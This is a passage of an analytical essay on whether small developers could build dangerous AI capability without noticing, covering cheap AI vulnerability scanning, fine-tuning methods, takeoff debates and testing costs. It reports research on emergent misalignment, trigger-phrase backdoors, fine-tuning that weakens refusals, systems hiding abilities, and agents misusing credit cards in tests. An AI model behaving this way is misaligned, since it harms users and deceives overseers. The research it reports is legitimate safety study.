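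These lags limit what a small team can discover. If it gets better performance from GLM-5.3 than Z.ai did in its tests, Anthropic or OpenAI has probably measured a similar ability in one of its own models months before. Those companies would still learn who else now has the ability and how little it cost.

### AISLE and the FreeBSD flaw

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's showcase example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system that many servers run. AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, soon argued that much cheaper models could do a good part of the work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company gave eight models the faulty function, with some explanation of where it sat in the system, and asked for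 a security assessment. All eight found the flaw in a single reply. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. But the eight also included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini Flash Lite, which is closed.

Results varied far more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem and Kimi K2 part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

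Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search in advance. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and AISLE gave the models only the relevant few, sometimes with a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an unaided search. The code-scanning company Semgrep ran a test closer to an unaided search, in which it pointed open and closed models in Claude Code at the two files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep named the function. Both companies sell security tools, so both have an interest in the outcome.

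A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 functions containing five real flaws would produce about 6,670 alarms, only five of them correct. That estimate is probably too high, because ordinary code should set off fewer alarms than a recently repaired function, but even a tenth as many would overwhelm a hobbyist.

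An attacker who finds a flaw also has to turn it into a working exploit. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and finds that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this step. AISLE's models had no tools and only discussed how an exploit might work. In the joint British and American tests that summer, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target on 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average.

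AISLE answered the first two objections with an experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code that feeds a model every file in a codebase, one at a time. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews each reported flaw several times and searches the rest of the code for evidence against it. The table compares the first test, which used the isolated function, with the scanner, which had to handle the whole 1,653-line file.

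| Model | Found the flaw, function only | Recognized the repair, function only | Found the flaw, scanner | Recognized the repair, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The repeated reviews eliminated GPT-OSS-20b's false alarms on this file but led to one missed detection. Three runs per cell are too few to support finer conclusions.

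AISLE then scanned the core of FreeBSD, some 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of alarms remained after the automatic review. The company's staff checked the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating another that appears to be 26 years old. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the model comparisons, cost less than $100 in model fees.

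That scan used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest closed model at the time. AISLE tried the open models only on files it already knew contained a flaw, though all three found the 26-year-old bug at least twice. Fort reports that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier, and does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with it. The experiment shows that a cheap model in a simple program can find some real flaws in an enormous codebase, if experts sort the results. An amateur who ran the same program would get the same hundreds of alarms, might not be able to tell which ones mattered, and could dismiss a serious flaw as noise.

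The point about exploitation held for only a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Z.ai's open model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), the same model used public fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A startup or a determined hobbyist could pay that, but GLM-5.3 is a flagship model, far too large to run on a gaming card.

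### Cheap ways to change a model

GLM-5.3 also shows how much can change without a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai is a large company, and its post-training probably cost far more than a small developer could spend, but small developers use cheaper versions of the same methods.

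Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a cluster of expensive chips, so most small developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction. If a layer is a table *W* of *d* × *d* numbers, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The developer trains 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*², or 160,000 instead of 25 million when *d* = 5,000 and *r* = 16. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combined this with quantization and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte card. LoRA works well for teaching a format, a style or a narrow task, but a correction this small has less room for a large body of new knowledge.

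Distillation is fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning that a Gemini model had written, and trained an open Qwen model on them for 26 minutes. The Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition nearly doubled. A thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so the training probably taught the model to reason at length with knowledge it already had.

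Reinforcement learning requires a way to check the model's answers, but doesn't require answers from a teacher. This makes it suitable for mathematics and code. It is also the most expensive of these methods, because the model has to generate an enormous number of attempts. For *DeepScaleR*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) spent about $4,500 training a model of only 1.5 billion parameters this way.

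Merging combines models that other people have fine-tuned. The simplest method takes a weighted average of their parameters, which works if the models descend from the same original. *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2025), from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI, describes a program that searches for good mixtures. The program combined a model fluent in Japanese with two that were good at mathematics, and the merged model could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. This required no training, but the program had to test many mixtures.

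| Method | Underlying model | Computation | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | about 7 hours on one H100 chip | AIME 2024, 30 competition problems | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (Luo and colleagues) | a distilled Qwen model, 1.5 billion | 3,800 hours on one A100 chip | AIME 2024 | 28.8% | 43.1% |
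| Merging (Akiba and colleagues) | three models of 7 billion | a search, without training | 250 word problems in Japanese | 30.0% for the best of the three | 52.0% |

The distillation figure leaves out the cost of choosing the questions and of failed experiments. In the merging test, an answer counted only if the model reasoned in Japanese, so the two mathematics models lost marks for language as well as arithmetic. The gains were large relative to the underlying models, but better closed models already existed when each team published.

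Distillation can make a model look better than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports on open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought they were competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks the training examples did not cover. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. A White House memorandum of April 2026 made a similar claim about Chinese models distilled from American ones. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this no longer holds consistently and gives the cyber ability of GLM-5.1 as an example. When Kimi K3 did poorly on cyber tests, The Decoder took the result as support for the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models, but training the model less on security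 would produce the same result.

### Eight GPU-hours and a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere studied how far someone with a small fixed budget could improve a hacking agent. They started with an open-weight Qwen coding model of 32 billion parameters and allowed eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, which would cost $24 at $3 an hour. They tested the agent on InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 puzzles from hacking competitions for students.

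The team could use the budget for more attempts at each puzzle, more steps per attempt, or having the agent rewrite its prompt after a failure. The agent could also redesign its workflow, or the team could fine-tune the model on records of its own successes. No human expert or stronger model helped. Performance rose more than 40% relative to the starting point, so an agent that had solved 50 puzzles would now solve more than 70.

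Only the fine-tuning changed the model's parameters, so the 40% doesn't measure what retraining adds. The study is evidence about cheap improvement in general. Its result also can't be applied directly to AISI's estimate of the open-model lag, because AISI already allows five attempts per task and the study's puzzles are much easier than a corporate network. But a fixed test of a downloaded model misses some of the capability its new owner can add for the price of a meal.

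Two later projects better isolate the effect of training. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned open models on 486 records of solved security puzzles and gained up to 11.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), by the same team, used a model to invent such records from people's written accounts of solving past puzzles, and gained up to 13.1 points. Both results came from Amazon researchers who set out to build better security agents and measured them. A small developer could work with this amount of data but may lack the skill to assemble it.

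### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that never appear in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as its wishes or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers contained things such as praise for enslaving humanity or dangerous advice, while the original model gave no such answers.

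The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, as well as about code.

Training favours whatever change makes the examples more likely, which could be a narrow rule, "put flaws in code", or a general shift towards a malicious character. A plausible explanation is that the general shift can be easier to make, because the model has already learned to imitate such characters from the text people write. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), supports this. It identifies patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to morally dubious characters. Strengthening these patterns increased the bad behaviour, and weakening them reduced it. Further training on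 a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model.

Small developers could cause emergent misalignment by accident. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. A startup that trains a health assistant on unchecked text from the internet might include bad medical advice. It would then probably test the assistant on health questions, and might never see how the assistant behaves with access to somebody's email.

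The added danger in these cases is a propensity to misbehave unprompted. GPT-4o could already write a villain's speech or flawed code on request, and the training did not make it better at either. The training changed how it behaves when nobody asks for such things. In the notation used earlier, *C* is unchanged, so a capability test would show nothing new. To notice the change, the developer would have to watch many ordinary runs on varied subjects. Even that can fail, because Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase.

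Retraining can, however, expose a capability that a model's refusals had hidden. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless examples made models somewhat more likely to carry out harmful requests. A developer who took a refusal to mean that the model lacked the knowledge would have set *D* too low from the start.

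### Gains in ability that nobody intended

Some training improves abilities that its developers did not aim at. Sakana AI's merged model, which the team had optimized for mathematics, also beat larger models on general tests of Japanese. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards seem to have strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in the form of computer code, and they did little for models from other families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Qwen had probably seen many of the test questions in training, since it could often complete them from the first part, and on newly generated problems only accurate rewards helped reliably.

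Larger companies have reported unintended gains in dangerous skills. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to exploit software and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In its announcement of GLM-5.3, quoted by KrASIA, Z.ai described "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". The word "emergent" suggests that the cyber capabilities were a by-product, though it is also useful for marketing. Both companies noticed the gains, and Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

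If better programming brings better hacking with it, a small developer who retrains an open model to write code could also improve its hacking and never check. This is plausible, but no documented case shows a small developer doing it to a dangerous degree without noticing. The closest case is Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose drug-design software could propose toxic compounds, but the company had built the toxicity predictions on purpose. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because a case is documented only after somebody tests the model. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They found stable limits for further-trained open models on most of their benchmarks, though none of those benchmarks measured hacking.

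## Whether a small group could pass the leading laboratories without knowing it

Every improvement described so far starts from a model that a larger organization trained. A more alarming possibility is that a few people find a different way to build AI, and their system surpasses the best systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before its developers realize how capable it is. If *L* is the level of the best laboratory system, this means *D* < *L* < *C*. People who take this possibility seriously argue that a small group could discover a much better method, that it would need little computing power, and that a system built with it would go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. They mostly aim to show that the rest of the world would get no warning, and say less about whether the developers would be ignorant too.

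### The missing insight

The economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at making improvements, so its ability would increase rapidly. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical scenario of that time as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a system that, on very little hardware, becomes far more capable than any human within days, weeks or months.

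The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious case for small projects in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought that an advanced AI system might rest on decades of work by scientists around the world, but that one person or a small group could have the last critical idea and put everything together. A system with many parts that need careful tuning would take a big project, but one that depends on getting a few basic principles right might not. Open publication and free software improve a small group's chances. Bostrom added that if only one missing idea holds AI back, the first system to include it could jump from below human level to far above it.

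Steven Byrnes, who studies what brains imply for AI safety, thinks there is a missing idea of this kind. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and people used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", that language models lack it, and that someone will find it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

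An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare, but points to wheels on suitcases and to Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. That example now weakens the case for a small group, because Alpöge and Anthropic proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. That month OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a proof like OpenAI's to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

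These proofs also count against part of Byrnes's case. He wrote in 2025 that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, and that they would remain research tools, much like a programming environment. In mathematics, they have already gone beyond existing human knowledge. A better algorithm could still exist, since the brain is an example of one. But if AI systems discover it, the laboratories with the best models and the most chips will probably find it first. Byrnes answered an earlier version of this point by saying that he wasn't sure he cared who makes the discovery, but it matters a great deal to whether a small group could pass the leading laboratories.

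### Many small gains or a few large ones

Hanson thought that AI would arrive gradually, as farming and industry did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes this view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention becoming a starting point for others. On this view, a group that invents one piece still needs everyone else's, and its competitors have time to copy its invention.

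The history of language models fits Hanson's picture less well than one might expect. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations of that period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They traced most of the rest to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla.

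A few large ideas seem to have mattered more than a long series of small ones. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to roughly a tenfold gain at most. He takes this to suggest that researchers soon come close to the best an approach allows. If so, a new approach could also mature fast, though he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

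But the large ideas gave their full benefit only with large amounts of computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews the figures from the same research. A Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations was as good as an LSTM trained with six times as many. With 10¹⁷ operations the advantage was 28-fold, and at the scale of the original Transformer in 2017 it was about 91-fold, so each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubled it. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain from better algorithms is 21,400-fold if computation grows as it did, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ operations.

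A small group could still have the idea behind a major advance. The eight inventors of the Transformer worked at Google, but they trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, which a small group could have afforded. The smaller model took twelve hours and the larger took three and a half days. The result was a better translation program, and turning the design into GPT-4 took several more years and vastly more computation. The research behind Chinchilla was harder to afford, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models to discover that earlier large models had been trained on too little data for their size.

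A small group could thus badly underestimate the value of a new method. It might measure a threefold gain on a small model without knowing that the gain would be a hundredfold at a laboratory's scale. But the group's own system would still be small and weak, and somebody would have to spend a fortune to make it strong. Very few organizations can do so, and they tend to measure how capable the resulting system is.

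### A gaming card instead of a data centre

Byrnes avoids this difficulty by supposing that the new method needs hardly any computation. He guesses, from his opinions about what the brain computes, that something like one consumer gaming card would be enough to train and run a system as able and as fast as a human. He puts the training at less than a thousandth of the computation that language models were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². A reader of his post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's system would cost at most about $13,000 to train. He expects that tens of thousands of groups or people could do it once the method is known.

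With existing methods, a small group seems to have no hope of matching the leading laboratories. A group with $10,000 can buy about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while the largest training runs now use around 10²⁶, a figure that Forethought takes from a policy proposal. To match those runs, the group would have to find, alone and in one step, a method about 6,700 times more efficient. That is 43 times the whole field's efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at the scale of 10¹⁸ operations, but only about a third of its gain at the scale of the largest runs.

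The computation and money needed to repeat what a laboratory has already done fall quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability will drop about twentyfold in a year, with an 80% chance that the drop is between twofold and 200-fold. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote nanochat, a small open program that can train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that this difference might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently, and 8 from better data. A hobbyist can now train a model that would have been at the frontier seven years ago, but the laboratories have all of these advantages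 too and have since moved the frontier forward.

The most detailed objection to Byrnes came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the post. Greenblatt expects people to first discover an inefficient version of any new method, which might need a thousand times more computation than a brain to do the same work. Someone with a large cluster would then run that version, perhaps combined with a language model, and automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming card.

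Byrnes had already argued in the post that every gradual story needs a bottleneck, something that holds back a new kind of AI for hundreds of person-years of work after it can already do impressive things. He cannot think of one, and he expects about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help researchers with the details once they understand the brain in outline. Greenblatt answers that making the algorithm efficient is itself the slow part. Language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and they still took many years to reach their current abilities. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because a simple idea has taken a long time to refine before, and nobody has yet built a working mind from neuroscience papers.

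### Would the group notice?

In Bostrom's rough formula for the speed of a takeoff, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky's scenario is fast because the AI works on itself, which increases the effort. Byrnes instead expects recalcitrance to be low. He thinks that 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate the first impressive results of the new method from superintelligence, and that the gap will last two years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, puts millions of person-years in the same gap. At the low end of Byrnes's estimate, a single training run passes both points, perhaps within the same week.

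Another reader objected that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain contains, say, twenty innovations, engineers who have found five should already have something worth noticing. Byrnes replied that language models would be better at anything an incomplete system could do, so few people would pay attention to it until it was almost finished. A third reader compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Earlier engines all worked, but the copy may not run until the last piece is in.

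The game of Go gives some idea of how fast an AI system can improve. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game in 2017 by playing itself, starting from random moves. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page, records that Yudkowsky and Hanson each wrote a post about what it implied for their dispute. Greenblatt reads DeepMind's data as showing that one version went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. A developer who didn't check the program during those 25 hours would have missed the change. But Go programs as a whole had taken many years to go from weak human play to the level of the best players, and DeepMind, which used Google's computing power, was tracking the program's rating throughout.

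Developers often learn what their systems can do from ordinary use, as with the voice message in Marrakesh. Byrnes thinks ordinary use would give no warning here. A group that needs few chips has little need for customers, and its engineers would rather improve the model than turn it into a product. He expects that superintelligence may arrive while the developers are still testing and exploring. The public would not know, but the developers would be looking for the system's abilities. They would be unaware of them only during one training run, which he estimates would take a couple of weeks, and then until the first serious test.

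Two features of Byrnes's scenario could prolong a group's ignorance of what its system can do. A system that keeps learning may fail a test and work out the answer later, so the test result may soon be out of date. Byrnes also expects such systems to be prone to deception, and a deceptive system might hide its abilities. If he is right about the method, these are serious reasons to think that a group could be wrong about its own creation, but they don't make it more likely that the method exists.

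### Very small models for puzzles

Two projects from 2025 looked like early signs that a small group could make a breakthrough. The startup Sapient Intelligence reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million parameters, scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Many far larger language models scored lower. A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on those puzzles and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which costs less than $900 at $3 per chip-hour.

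The models take a puzzle and a draft answer, then repeatedly update an internal state and use it to improve the draft. This lets a tiny network do a long computation. However, the network only takes in and produces grids, so it cannot read a sentence or write a program. Its training also included the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. Within months, general language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had far outscored it on the harder set.

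Both teams knew their scores because they were working to improve them. Jolicoeur-Martineau was surprised to measure worse results after adding layers to the network. Sapient seems to have been wrong about why its model worked. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model and found that its hierarchy contributed little compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, and that most of the benefit came from the repeated correction. It also measured a lower score, 32%, on puzzles that Sapient had not seen. A small group can evidently build something new on a small budget without understanding why it works, and in this case the misunderstanding made the design look better than it was.

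### The startup that proved a conjecture

A startup came closer to outdoing the laboratories in November 2026, when it announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. Matt Pines, Alex Klokus and Alexander Wissner-Gross had launched the company that September to build an AI physics laboratory, according to a press release by Physical Superintelligence (2026).

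The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree, however many variables there are. This matters because a quantum computer that reads its input *T* times answers "yes" with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input's bits. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant. The theorem guarantees that for most inputs this takes only a fixed power of *T* reads. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted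 Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits how often a computer must read the data, not how long the whole computation takes.

Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. The company ran its own research system on its own infrastructure, using many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day the system had a complete proof, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The company then gave the system related open problems, and while working on them the system improved the result twice.

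The company almost certainly knew what its system had done. It had chosen the problem, it had a checker that could recognize success, and it told Aaronson several weeks before the announcement. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to the company's software and how much to Anthropic's model. He was surprised that OpenAI's large batch of proofs in October did not include this one, and supposes that OpenAI must have tried. If so, a startup succeeded where a frontier laboratory had failed, but it used an unreleased model that Anthropic, another frontier laboratory, had paid to train. Within three weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had each produced proofs of more famous problems. The case shows that a small team with good software can reach a result first, but not that such a team can get ahead on its own computing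 power, let alone by accident.

### Research agents for one person

A hobbyist can now leave the experiments to a coding agent. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a short program that has an agent work on a cut-down version of nanochat using one graphics card. The agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen, keeps the change if the result improved, and tries again. It can run about 100 experiments in a night. In Karpathy's trial, the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

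Hanson described this kind of progress, in which many small gains add up. A group with $10,000 would need to improve by a factor of 6,700, which would take about 76 two-day rounds, or five months, if every round brought the same improvement. Later rounds will bring less because the easy changes run out, and the laboratories can run the same loop on thousands of chips.

A developer who wakes up to twenty changes in the code may not know why any of them works, but the log records how much each one helped. Five minutes on a good data-centre chip is about 10¹⁷ operations. At that scale, the Transformer already had a 28-fold advantage over the LSTM. Nobody reading the log would overlook a gain like that, even if they had no idea how much larger it would become with more computation.

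The log covers only what the agent measured, which here was text prediction. A developer who asks an agent to make an assistant "better", without naming a test, gets no such record. The agent might add memory, new tools or a round of fine-tuning overnight, and the developer might check only that the assistant still answers. The system would almost certainly remain below the frontier, since it would still run on somebody else's model, but its owner would know even less about it than a developer who had made the changes by hand.

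## Whether small developers can tell what they have built

A developer who has lost track of what an agent can do could find out by testing it. The argument's third premise is that small developers don't test their agents, and the usual explanation is that testing is too difficult and expensive for them. The difficulty and cost depend a great deal on what they want to know.

### What a proper test takes

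Suppose a startup has built an agent that repairs code. To find out whether it could also break into computers, somebody first has to think of the question. Nobody at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals thought of a similar question about the company's own work until an outsider asked. The startup then needs tasks whose solutions the model did not see in training, so the best-known public ones are poor candidates. Researchers often keep test items private for this reason. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark for agents that work with viral sequence data, and its creators share the full set only on request so that the answers don't leak into training data.

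Testing a model also requires someone who knows the right answers. A hacking puzzle is easy to grade because the agent either finds the hidden password or doesn't, but biology questions are harder. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A hobbyist reading a model's answers to such questions could not tell the good ones from the bad.

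Developers need to test an agent where it can't do damage. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks and then searched the logs for bad behaviour. In a simulated airline booking system, some agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card. If the test had used a real account, the developer would have had to request refunds for those payments.

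One attempt at each task is not enough to tell what an agent can do. To be 95% confident that its success rate on a task is below *p*, a developer needs to see it fail *n* times in a row, where (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* independent failures at a success rate of *p*, is at most 5%. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. Eight failures in a row rule out only success rates above 31%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures, which cost about $975 for a single task at $3.26 an attempt, a typical price for an agent repairing real software.

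Repeated runs can also change what a score means. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. The 25% is the relevant figure for a startup selling the agent. Someone looking for hidden abilities would instead count the tasks the agent solved at least once. Over eight runs, that share must be higher than the single-run average.

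Finally, developers have to work to elicit a model's abilities. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models whose abilities it tracks. Elicitation also takes computation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the newest models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. A developer who stops at the smaller budget will underestimate the length of task the model can complete by a factor of seven, and nothing in the result will indicate the error. AISI's remedy is to keep raising the budget until the results stop improving, but a hobbyist who pays by the token will be reluctant to do that.

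### The price of a benchmark run

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the best public record of what testing agents costs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or less than $2 an attempt, to test nine models on nine benchmarks. They ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Hugging Face calculates that running each combination eight times would have cost about $320,000. The data have since grown to 29,923 attempts, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations are still missing because they cost too much to run.

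A small developer usually has only one agent to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) calculates the cost of running one agent on every task in each of seven HAL benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | changes flight bookings | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
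| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduces the results of papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | writes scientific programs | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | answers questions with web research and files | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (HAL's subset) | repairs real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The medians add up to $790. A startup can easily pay that, and a hobbyist can pay much less by using a cheap model. The least expensive GAIA run on the leaderboard cost $7.80. Harder tests are too expensive for most individuals. One pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, and ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Paying more doesn't guarantee a better measurement. One GAIA run that cost $2,828 scored 28.5%, while another agent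 scored 57.6% for $1,686.

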